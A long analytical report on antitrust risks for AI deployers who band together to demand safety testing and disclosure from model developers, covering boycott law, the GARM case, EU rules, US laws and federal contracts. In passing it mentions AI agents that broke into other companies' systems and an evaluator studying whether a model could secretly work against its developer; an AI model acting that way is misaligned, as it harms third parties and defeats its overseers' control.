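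A good cause does not excuse a boycott over pay. In 1983, lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within about two weeks. The Supreme Court later held the boycott unlawful per se, although the lawyers argued that better pay would mean better representation. It distinguished their boycott from one that the First Amendment protected, in which Black residents of a Mississippi county refused to shop at white-owned stores to win equal rights. A bank that wants test results to reduce its own costs is closer to the lawyers than to the Mississippi residents, but unlike the lawyers, it isn't asking for money.

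### When separate decisions become an agreement

A bank may refuse to buy from any developer, and ten banks may refuse at the same time if each does so for its own reasons. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if they have agreed, but a court can infer an agreement from circumstances. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent one letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked each to impose the same restrictions on rival cinemas. The distributors complied. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to establish an agreement, because each distributor knew that the plan depended on the others and joined in.

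This is awkward for the conditional pledge, which is written proof that every member acted because the others did. Penalties for defectors and a public count of signatures also make the agreement easier to prove, although all three features make a joint refusal more likely to hold.

### Buying groups in the European Union

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors cover joint purchasing in much more detail than current American guidance does.

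The guidelines distinguish a buying group, whose members negotiate together with the supplier's knowledge, from a *buyer cartel*, whose members agree among themselves on prices or other terms and then each deal with the supplier as if acting alone. The Commission treats a buyer cartel as unlawful by its nature, much as an American court would treat price fixing. Negotiating openly therefore gives a group of deployers legal protection as well as bargaining power.

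A buying group is unlikely to cause concern if its members' combined share is at most 15 per cent in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. Suppose banks account for a tenth of a developer's sales. The group in the earlier example accounted for 51 per cent of the developer's sales to banks, which was enough to make it concede. That group would account for only about 5 per cent of the developer's total sales, and a smaller share of all sales of comparable models. It could therefore put real pressure on one developer without having much power over the whole market. The limit is harder to meet in the market where the banks sell. The ten largest banks in a small country may hold most of its current accounts, so they would exceed the limit however little AI they bought. The group could still be lawful, but the banks would have to assess its effects.

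Under the guidelines, members of a buying group may threaten to break off negotiations, or stop ordering for a time, to get better terms. The Commission will not usually treat this as unlawful by its nature, but it still looks at the effects. It would not be as lenient with a group that set out to shut a competing buyer out of the market.

Standard contract terms are usually lawful if any competitor can help to write them, nobody has to use them and everyone can obtain them. Terms that fix prices or reduce customers' choice of products need closer study. The guidelines also allow companies to share a database on how sustainable their suppliers' practices are, as long as each company remains free to buy from any supplier. The Commission's concept of sustainability includes human rights, but it is unclear how far it extends to the safety of AI models.

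Public bodies have more freedom to act together. In a 2006 case about Spanish hospitals, the EU's Court of Justice held that a body buying goods for a non-commercial purpose is not acting as a business, so competition rules do not apply to the purchase. Dutch ministries, and probably most Dutch universities, could rely on this ruling when SURF and SLM advised them against Copilot.

American cities have less protection. A 1984 federal law bars antitrust damages against local governments, but courts can still order them to stop the violation. A city needs clear authorisation from its state to have full immunity. Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2026 First-Quarter Update* (2026) describes a recent decision that keeps this immunity narrow.

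### The advertisers' alliance and the suit by X

Large advertisers do not want their products to appear next to extremist posts or pirated films. In 2019, members of the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), including Mars, Unilever and Procter & Gamble, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to deal with this together. Justia Verdict's *Why Elon Musk's and X's Lawsuit Against Companies Who Have Stopped Advertising* (2024) notes that the WFA represents most of the world's largest buyers of advertising.

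GARM is the closest thing to a deployers' coalition that an American court has considered. Its members bought advertising from a few large platforms that no member could easily influence alone. They drew up common standards, similar to shared safety terms, for the content that should carry advertising. The standards first covered subjects such as piracy and spam, on which almost everyone agreed. According to Proskauer's *FTC Focus Ad Deal Signals Viewpoint Suppression Is a Risk*, which summarises a later government complaint, they expanded to debated social issues and, in June 2022, to misinformation.

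Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, relaxed its rules on content and later renamed it X. Many advertisers left. On August 6, 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) and several of its members in Texas, alleging that they had used the WFA's Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to organise an illegal boycott and had withheld billions of dollars in advertising. Republicans in Congress, led by Representative Jim Jordan, had already investigated GARM. Within days of the lawsuit, the WFA said it would close GARM.

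GARM had been careful about how it gave advice. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, an article openly hostile to X, quotes emails that X had filed with the court. In one, GARM's head told an advertiser that the group made no recommendations and that each member made its own spending decisions. In another, he told a company that had asked about Twitter to talk to the platform and decide for itself. These emails might have helped at a trial, but they did not stop X from suing.

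### Why the court dismissed the case

Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit on March 26, 2026, ruling that X would have no antitrust case even if the advertisers had conspired. She did not decide whether they had, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

A private plaintiff must show *antitrust injury*, meaning a loss caused by the harm to competition that makes the conduct unlawful. Simpson Thacher (2026), the firm that defended Tyson Foods, quotes the judge as saying that X complained only that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X". The judge described two ways a boycotted supplier might have a case and found that neither applied to X.

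A supplier might have a case if one of its competitors had arranged the boycott. Boyle cited an earlier dispute in which a hospital network had allegedly shut out one hospital to benefit a larger rival. Pinterest, which competes with X for advertising, was among the defendants, but X did not allege that Pinterest or any other platform had arranged the boycott to win X's customers.

A supplier might also have a case if the boycotters stood between it and other customers. In a 1914 Supreme Court case, timber retailers circulated lists of wholesalers that sold directly to the public, so that other retailers would avoid them. GARM did not buy advertising space to resell, and it did not tell X to stay away from anyone. According to the opinion in X's case, quoted in MediaPost's *Musk Taps Former U.S. Solicitor General To Represent X* (2026), the advertisers "merely decided that they would not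 buy from X for their own advertising needs".

Both exceptions matter for AI. A group of banks buying a model for their own customer assistants resembles the advertisers. A group of integrators, which resell access to the model inside their own products, is more like the timber shops, particularly if the developer also sells directly to the same customers. If a coalition included a rival developer, or a cloud company with its own models, a developer it refused to buy from would have an argument that X lacked. This is another reason to keep AI vendors out of any group that might refuse to buy.

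Boyle did not let X rewrite its complaint, which already had 165 paragraphs. She dismissed the claims against several foreign defendants for lack of jurisdiction, as Gibson Dunn reports, and left X free to sue those companies elsewhere. She also dismissed a similar suit by Rumble, a video platform, without ruling on the merits, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit*.

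### The appeal and the end of GARM

X appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In July 2026 it dropped its claims against the WFA after a settlement in which the WFA agreed not to bring back GARM or start anything similar (Engadget 2026, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*). X continued the case against ten advertisers. In August the US Justice Department filed a brief supporting X, arguing that Boyle had misjudged the question of antitrust injury (Koenig 2026, *DOJ Backs X Corp.'s 5th Circ. Advertiser Boycott Appeal*). By early November, Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands had urged the court not to revive the suit (Perlman 2026, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

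Boyle's reasoning has critics besides X and the Justice Department. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* sets out a brief that supports neither party. The institute argues that Boyle confused two questions: whether the alleged boycott harmed competition and whether, if it did, X's loss came from that harm. The institute takes no position on the first but thinks the answer to the second is plainly yes, because powerful buyers that shut out a seller injure it directly. The law professor John Yun, who supports X's appeal, makes a similar point in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (2026), relying partly on the Indiana dentists case. Their view fits the Supreme Court's ruling for the beet farmers, who were also suppliers.

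If the Fifth Circuit agrees, a developer could more easily meet the injury requirement when its customers refuse to buy, but it would still have to show harm to competition. According to the institute, Boyle also found that X had not alleged such harm, so X could win the argument about injury and still lose the case. But a developer that met both requirements could demand the group's internal emails, and the members would face years of expense before a trial.

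The advertisers' conduct has held up in court so far, but GARM closed 19 months before the ruling, and the settlement prevents the WFA from reviving it. Techdirt also relays reports that X, as part of its sales process, threatened to add companies to the suit if they did not advertise. A lawsuit can thus act as a penalty for cooperation, like those Posner and colleagues describe.

In the threshold game, even a small expected legal bill could deter buyers from refusing. In the group of ten buyers at even odds, refusing brought in about 2.5 on average and cost 2, so an expected bill of more than about 0.5 per member would make refusing a losing choice, even if every member was sure to win in court. The organiser is an even easier target, since it usually has less money than its members. A group could prepare by agreeing in advance how to share the cost of a defence, but this is another common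 expense that each member would prefer to leave to the others.

### Government action against common standards

In April 2026 the FTC and eight states filed a complaint against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, three agencies that buy advertising space on behalf of advertisers. The FTC alleged that they had colluded with their main competitors, through GARM and another trade association, to set a common "Brand Safety Floor". The three settled at once. Omnicom and IPG had accepted a similar order in 2025 as a condition of their merger. After filing a complaint on June 30, 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with Havas, the last of the six big agencies. The orders bar the agencies from agreeing on common brand safety standards and from restricting advertising on biased and politically motivated criteria.

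The FTC's theory differs from X's. The agencies compete for advertisers' business, partly by offering better or cheaper ways to keep advertisements away from unwelcome content. The FTC says the common floor ended that competition, and that the victims included the agencies' own clients, who lost a choice of standards. Under this theory, a common standard can be unlawful even if nobody refuses to buy anything. The ruling against X does not protect against such a claim, because the FTC, unlike a private company, does not have to show antitrust injury.

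No court has tested the theory, because all the agencies settled and a judge who approves a settlement does not find that anyone broke the law. Only one commissioner voted on each of the two complaints, and another was recused. The agencies had also made the FTC's work easier. Proskauer quotes an advertising executive who described GARM as a place where agencies left "their competitive relationships at the door".

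Still, a group of deployers should take the theory seriously. Banks may compete on how safe their assistants are. If they all agreed to accept any model that passed one set of tests, the FTC could argue that they had agreed not to compete on safety beyond that point. Leaving each bank free to ask for more would not fully answer that argument, because the FTC objected to a floor in advertising too. Terms on disclosure carry much less legal risk. A published test result does not fix how safe a product must be, and it gives each bank more information for choosing a better model than its rivals have.

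The subject of the standard also matters. Much of the FTC's complaint concerns "misinformation" and the loss of income for political speech. A group that asked developers to limit political bias in their models would attract more attention from the current FTC than one that asked for notice of security flaws.

### Missing guidance and proposed exemptions

Until December 2024, companies that wanted to work together could consult guidelines that the FTC and the Justice Department issued in 2000. These explained how the agencies judged agreements between competitors and said that they would rarely challenge one whose members had 20 per cent of the market or less. The agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. They had already withdrawn older guidance for hospitals, under which a joint purchasing group was normally safe if it bought less than 35 per cent of the product sold and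 spending on it equalled less than 20 per cent of each member's revenue. Most banks would easily pass the revenue test for AI models, but a software company built on one model might not.

On February 23, 2026, the DOJ and FTC asked the public whether they should write new guidelines on competitor collaboration. They had not released a draft at that point, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, and do not appear to have released one since. Comments closed on April 24, according to Cadwalader's *In a Once-In-A-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* (2026).

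Officials have sent mixed signals. Pillsbury quotes Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said that collaborations that help competition are "not only permissible but also encouraged". But the department backed X six months after opening the inquiry. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, dissented from the withdrawal of the old guidelines, but when he announced the advertising case he named "economic boycotts" as conduct that distorts competition. He is unlikely to view a joint refusal favorably merely because its members call it a safety measure.

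Congress could remove the doubt with an exemption. An existing law guarantees that companies that register a joint research or production venture will have it judged under the rule of reason, and that they will pay only actual damages if they lose. Deployers that tested models together might qualify, but an agreement on what to buy almost certainly would not. In 2004 Congress extended the law to organisations that write technical standards, but not to the companies that participate in them.

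Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have put forward a bill on AI safety cooperation. How much any such proposal would help deployers depends on whom it protects. An exemption that covered only developers would benefit their customers by letting developers share information about dangerous flaws, but it would not protect customers who agreed on terms to demand. If it were broad enough, it might also let developers agree on how little to disclose, which would take away the argument the Indiana dentists' case gives buyers. Deployers need an exemption that explicitly covers agreements among customers on testing, disclosure and incident notice.

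Since a Supreme Court decision in 1961, competitors have had strong legal protection when they lobby the government together, even for a rule that hurts somebody else's business. This may be partly why JPMorgan, General Motors and the other members of America's AI Deployer Council have gone to Washington rather than to OpenAI.

### Five designs in order of legal risk

| Design | Legal risk | Main source of the risk | How a group can reduce it |
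|---|---|---|---|
| Published questions | Very low | Members discuss which vendors to avoid | Publish the answers without a recommendation |
| Shared audits | Low | Members learn each other's prices or plans | Have an outside auditor report only on the developer |
| Voluntary model clause | Low to moderate | The clause works as a common standard of quality | Keep to disclosure, and let anyone use, change or ignore it |
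| Joint negotiation | Moderate | The group has a large market share or bargains over price | Tell the developer, leave out price, and let members deal separately |
| Joint refusal | High | Members have agreed not to buy | Admit only companies that buy for their own use, and set a time limit |

Shared audits now seem slightly less risky than a model clause, because the cases against the advertising agencies make common standards look riskier. An audit establishes what a developer does and leaves each bank to decide whether that is good enough. Before 2026, many lawyers might have considered audits the riskier of the two, since auditors can learn confidential facts.

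In a joint negotiation, requiring that any discount for one member go to all of them is the best tactic against a developer that tries to divide the group, but it is also one of the legally riskiest. Members will want to check each other's prices, and competitors that share prices risk a claim of price fixing. A group could have an independent lawyer check the prices and tell members only whether the developer has complied. Clauses that give all members the same non-price terms, such as longer notice of model changes, carry less risk.

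The legal risk of a joint refusal to buy depends heavily on its design. A refusal would be hardest to defend if rival banks with a large market share refused every developer until fees fell, or if a competing developer had helped to organise it. The risk is much smaller if a few companies from different industries postpone for three months any new purchases from a developer that will not publish its tests. These companies don't compete with each other, so they cannot easily be accused of restricting competition among themselves. Before acting, members can also ask the Justice Department to review the plan and state whether it currently intends to challenge it. The department's answer would not prevent a developer from suing.

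## Whether law, insurers or one large buyer can supply the terms instead

Deployers may not need to organize and bargain for safety terms themselves. A legislature can impose the terms on every developer, an insurer can make them a condition of cover, and a government that buys for millions of employees can negotiate them alone. So far, each of these routes has produced less for customers than it could have.

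### The case for a law

In the example of the ten rival banks, a bank gained 24.5 by defecting while the others refused. If a law requires every developer to publish its tests, nobody can buy a model without them, so that gain disappears. Banks don't have to go without the model, and nobody has to organise a boycott and worry about being sued for it. A regulator could also split the €200,000 cost of a published test by charging each of the 100 banks €2,000.

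A law can also cover harm that deployers have no commercial reason to prevent, such as a stranger using the model to plan an attack. This is probably the best argument for legislation, and it holds however well buyers organise.

However, somebody has to get the law passed, and banks can free ride on a lobbying campaign too, as Olson pointed out. Lobbying does cost a buyer less than refusing to buy. In the group of 100 at even odds, a buyer's expected gain from taking part was 0.8, which is too little to justify giving up the model at a cost of 2 but enough to justify contributing 0.5 to a campaign that needed the support of just over half the group. The developers lobby as well, and the resulting law may require much less than the deployers wanted.

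### What the EU AI Act gives deployers

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them in two versions. Regulators can obtain the fuller version, described in Annex XI. Companies that build the model into their own systems get the Annex XII version, which Punzi and colleagues describe as a strict subset of the other. The Annex XII version includes the model's intended tasks, the inputs it accepts and the type and origin of its training data. Only the regulators' version includes the main design choices and, for the most capable models, the results of the developer's own evaluations. Developers therefore already have to document the pre-release tests that deployers might ask for, but the law does not entitle customers to see them.

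The right to the Annex XII documents also depends on who builds the system. A bank that builds its own assistant on a developer's API is entitled to them, but one that buys a finished assistant from an integrator has to rely on what the integrator passes on.

To find out what a builder needs to know, Punzi and colleagues turned the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions, using their hiring system as the example. One question is whether the builder can see the whole calculation behind a candidate's score, including any steps that a bought model performs. Another is whether the builder has identified events at a supplier, such as a model update, that could cause errors. The builder can examine some of the intermediate steps if the model is open, but with a closed model it relies on its own tests and whatever the developer has documented. They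 have not yet tested the checklist in user studies, so the gap they describe is based on a close reading of the law, not a count of builders who failed to comply.

The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a standard form for this documentation. Punzi and colleagues think the Code largely follows the two annexes and leaves the gap open. Deployers could use one promise in it, though. Developers that sign the Code agree to answer further requests from builders who need the information to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days and subject to protections for trade secrets. A developer might dismiss a question from one small company, but would find it harder to dismiss the same question from 20 banks.

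Article 25(4) of the Act also requires the builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the builder needs. The EU's AI Office may recommend model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet published any. Until it does, a builder can borrow clauses from other bodies, including a set for public buyers drafted with the Commission's support, but it still has to persuade the developer to accept them.

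### What American laws make public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers less time to report incidents.

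| Law | What becomes public | What only the authorities get | What customers get by right |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Full documentation, with test results for the most capable models | Basic documentation, if they build on the model |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and summary of risk assessments | Incident reports, normally within 15 days | Nothing beyond the public documents |
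| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing beyond the public documents |

The published summaries are a public good, but they deal with catastrophic risks, which California's law defines as those that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that regularly gave bank customers ruinous advice would not normally qualify. Incident reports go to the state, which will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, so John Bailey's complaint about incident reporting was justified.

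Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. These audits could be more useful to deployers than a developer's description of its own work, but only if deployers can read enough of the results to compare developers.

The federal government reviews some frontier models before release under a voluntary framework, which it completed on August 1, 2026. It previewed the framework with selected companies but did not publish it. According to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release it. The review started as a mandatory 90-day process and became a voluntary 30-day one. A bank doesn't know what the government looked for when it reviewed a model, so the review can hardly replace a test the bank would otherwise ask for.

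### Evaluators inside the developers

Outside evaluators have gained more access to developers than customers have ever had. In October 2026, Anthropic gave company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams have to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

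METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). By contrast, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

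In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

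OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the company has not delivered it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each evaluator and can often choose which staff the evaluators meet. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement supports the claim that OpenAI can choose the staff.

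Even so, Apollo's terms are better than those METR worked under in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

All of this supports the rival view, because no customer had to hold out for any of it. Public alarm over AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems did more than any group of buyers has, and so did political pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under an accord with the White House. Deployers will be able to read the reports for free.

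But the evaluators mostly aren't studying what a bank would want to know. Apollo is examining whether a model could secretly work against its developer, not how often it gives a customer the wrong interest rate. The developers also chose the evaluators and negotiated the terms. An agreement that lasts four months may not be renewed, and customers have no contractual right to insist on renewal.

### Cheaper AI for the US government

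The US government should be well placed to get safety terms by itself. Under its OneGov programme, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates one deal with a supplier for all federal agencies. So far, these deals have mainly lowered prices. An agreement with OpenAI that was due to start on October 1, 2026, gives agencies 50 per cent off usage charges for 27 months, with no minimum order. GSA estimates the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, but the amount depends on what the agencies would otherwise have bought.

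The only protective terms in GSA's announcement concern government data. The federal version of OpenAI's contract has no provision on safety tests either, so the pooled demand appears to have secured a discount and some data protection, but not the tests.

Pooling may not explain the whole discount. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had each offered agencies a year of access for $1, which looks more like an attempt to win long-term customers than a concession to a tough negotiator. Staff who have used an assistant for a year will not want to lose it, which weakens the government's bargaining position in later talks. State and local governments can also use the new OpenAI deal. Members of the GovAI Coalition can therefore get the discount even if no developer has answered their questions, and will find it harder to justify holding out for answers.

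The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found a similar trade-off between convenience and safety terms. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases at four agencies and 44 related contracts and agreements. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted an AI tool to help communities plan for natural disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so they bought the tool under an existing one. That limited the AI terms they could add, and they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. A shared contract saves time, but if it is written without a testing requirement, every agency that uses it lacks one.

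The government is also less unified as a buyer than its size suggests. Officials at all four agencies told GAO that they had to work out how to buy AI on their own and would welcome contract terms that other agencies had already vetted. Yet none of the agencies systematically recorded what it had learned. The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned a suicide prevention tool in 2023 without documenting the lessons, although it had several other AI purchases for the same purpose.

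Sharing lessons between government offices is a small collective action problem, because the office that writes up its mistakes does the work and other offices benefit. The government can solve it more easily than rival banks could, because a department can order its staff to share what they know. GAO recommended this, and all four agencies agreed. The 13 purchases are not a representative sample, but officials at every agency described the same difficulty.

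### A federal clause on safety and use

In March 2026, the agency proposed a contract clause that came much closer to shared safety terms. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required a contractor to:

* report security incidents within 72 hours;
* give notice within seven days of finding that a change had materially weakened a model's safety guardrails;
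* make reasonable efforts to let the government try a major new version for 30 days before the old one disappeared;
* let the government run its own automated tests at any time.

These terms go well beyond the standard contracts, but most of them would have helped only the government. The draft told officials to keep contractors' confidential documents secret and did not require officials to share their own test methods. A bank would have learned nothing from the tests unless the developer fixed a fault they revealed.

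The same draft would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and would have barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. A developer's refusal policies are among its safety measures, so the government was asking for more testing but fewer restrictions.

Suppliers objected, and in June the agency issued a narrower version. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version limits the government's licence to the purposes of each contract and exempts trade secrets from disclosure. It does not cover AI built into common products such as word processors. According to PubKGroup, it keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Contractors would also have to pass specific duties on to the model's developer, which the GovAI Coalition's questionnaire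 did not reach.

The clause was still a proposal on August 3, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement sent the agency its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Its members account for a significant share of sales under the agency's contracts. Sellers can therefore organise too, and these sellers could easily agree on what to oppose because they were responding to one text from one buyer.

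### When the largest buyer wants fewer restrictions

The draft clause followed a dispute in which the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to loosen its safety terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic did not give in, the government ordered agencies to stop using its models, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) recounts.

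The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The government stopped buying from a leading developer, which is the step a coalition of deployers would find hardest. But it did so to get two limits on use removed, and those limits mainly protected people outside the contract, who had no part in the negotiation. A commercial deployer may have similar interests on a smaller scale. For example, a bank that finds its assistant too cautious will ask for fewer refusals. Leaving safety terms to the largest buyer therefore works only while that buyer wants the same terms as the others, and what a government wants can change after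 an election.

The dispute also shows that a developer may accept the loss of a very large customer rather than give up a term it cares enough about. Anthropic kept its position even though it stood to lose business across the federal government. A group of banks that asks a developer to give way on something equally important should not count on its size.

### Insurers

An insurer can solve part of the free-rider problem because it covers many deployers at once. Suppose better published tests would reduce the 100 banks' insured losses by €2 million, split equally among them, and one insurer covers 40 of the banks. It would save €800,000 in claims, so it could pay the whole €200,000 cost of obtaining the tests and still save €600,000. It could also require every bank it insures to use only models with published tests. Each bank would then have its own reason to insist on them, whatever its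 rivals did.

Insurers can also stop covering the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. An insurer that excludes AI has no AI claims to reduce, so it has little reason to ask how a developer tested its model. The bank then bears the loss itself and has more reason to care about testing, but it is no better able to get the results.

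A few insurers have begun to cover losses from AI. Since 2025, the Canadian company Armilla has offered insurance through Lloyd's of London against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, and it assesses each tool before insuring it. Each assessment covers one customer's product, and the parties mostly keep the results to themselves. Such assessments could give a developer a commercial reason to cooperate with testers, but the market is too new to tell whether insurers will demand the same tests from every developer.

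### What deployers can still ask for

The laws passed so far mostly don't cover ordinary business failures, and they take effect slowly. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission could not fine developers until August 2026. Crowell & Moring report that on November 17, 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, about six weeks before the Act takes effect. Many models on sale today will probably have been retired before the first Illinois audit.

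These laws do make it easier for deployers to agree on what to ask for. A group no longer has to invent a definition of an incident or decide what a test report should contain. It could ask each developer to:

* send business customers a version of any incident report that it files with a state;
* give them the evaluation results that it already prepares for the EU's AI Office, without details that would help an attacker;
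* give at least one outside evaluator the publication rights that METR has at Anthropic.

A developer would already have done most of the work for the first two. If sending customers an existing document costs the developer less than the document is worth to a single buyer, conceding costs less than paying even one buyer whose signature is crucial. Sending the document may cost more than it seems to, because a customer could use a frank incident report in a lawsuit. A group could reduce that risk by asking for the facts of an incident without an admission of fault.

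Law can also make a threat to refuse more believable, as privacy law did for the Dutch universities. Once a bank has to prove that its hiring system complies with the AI Act, it has a reason to avoid any model whose developer withholds the evidence it needs, even if no other bank does the same. This works best if developers also have duties, because a weak rule that binds only deployers may let developers do less. Banks could begin with the written agreements under Article 25(4), drafting one set of terms, submitting it to the AI Office and using it with developers before the official version appears.
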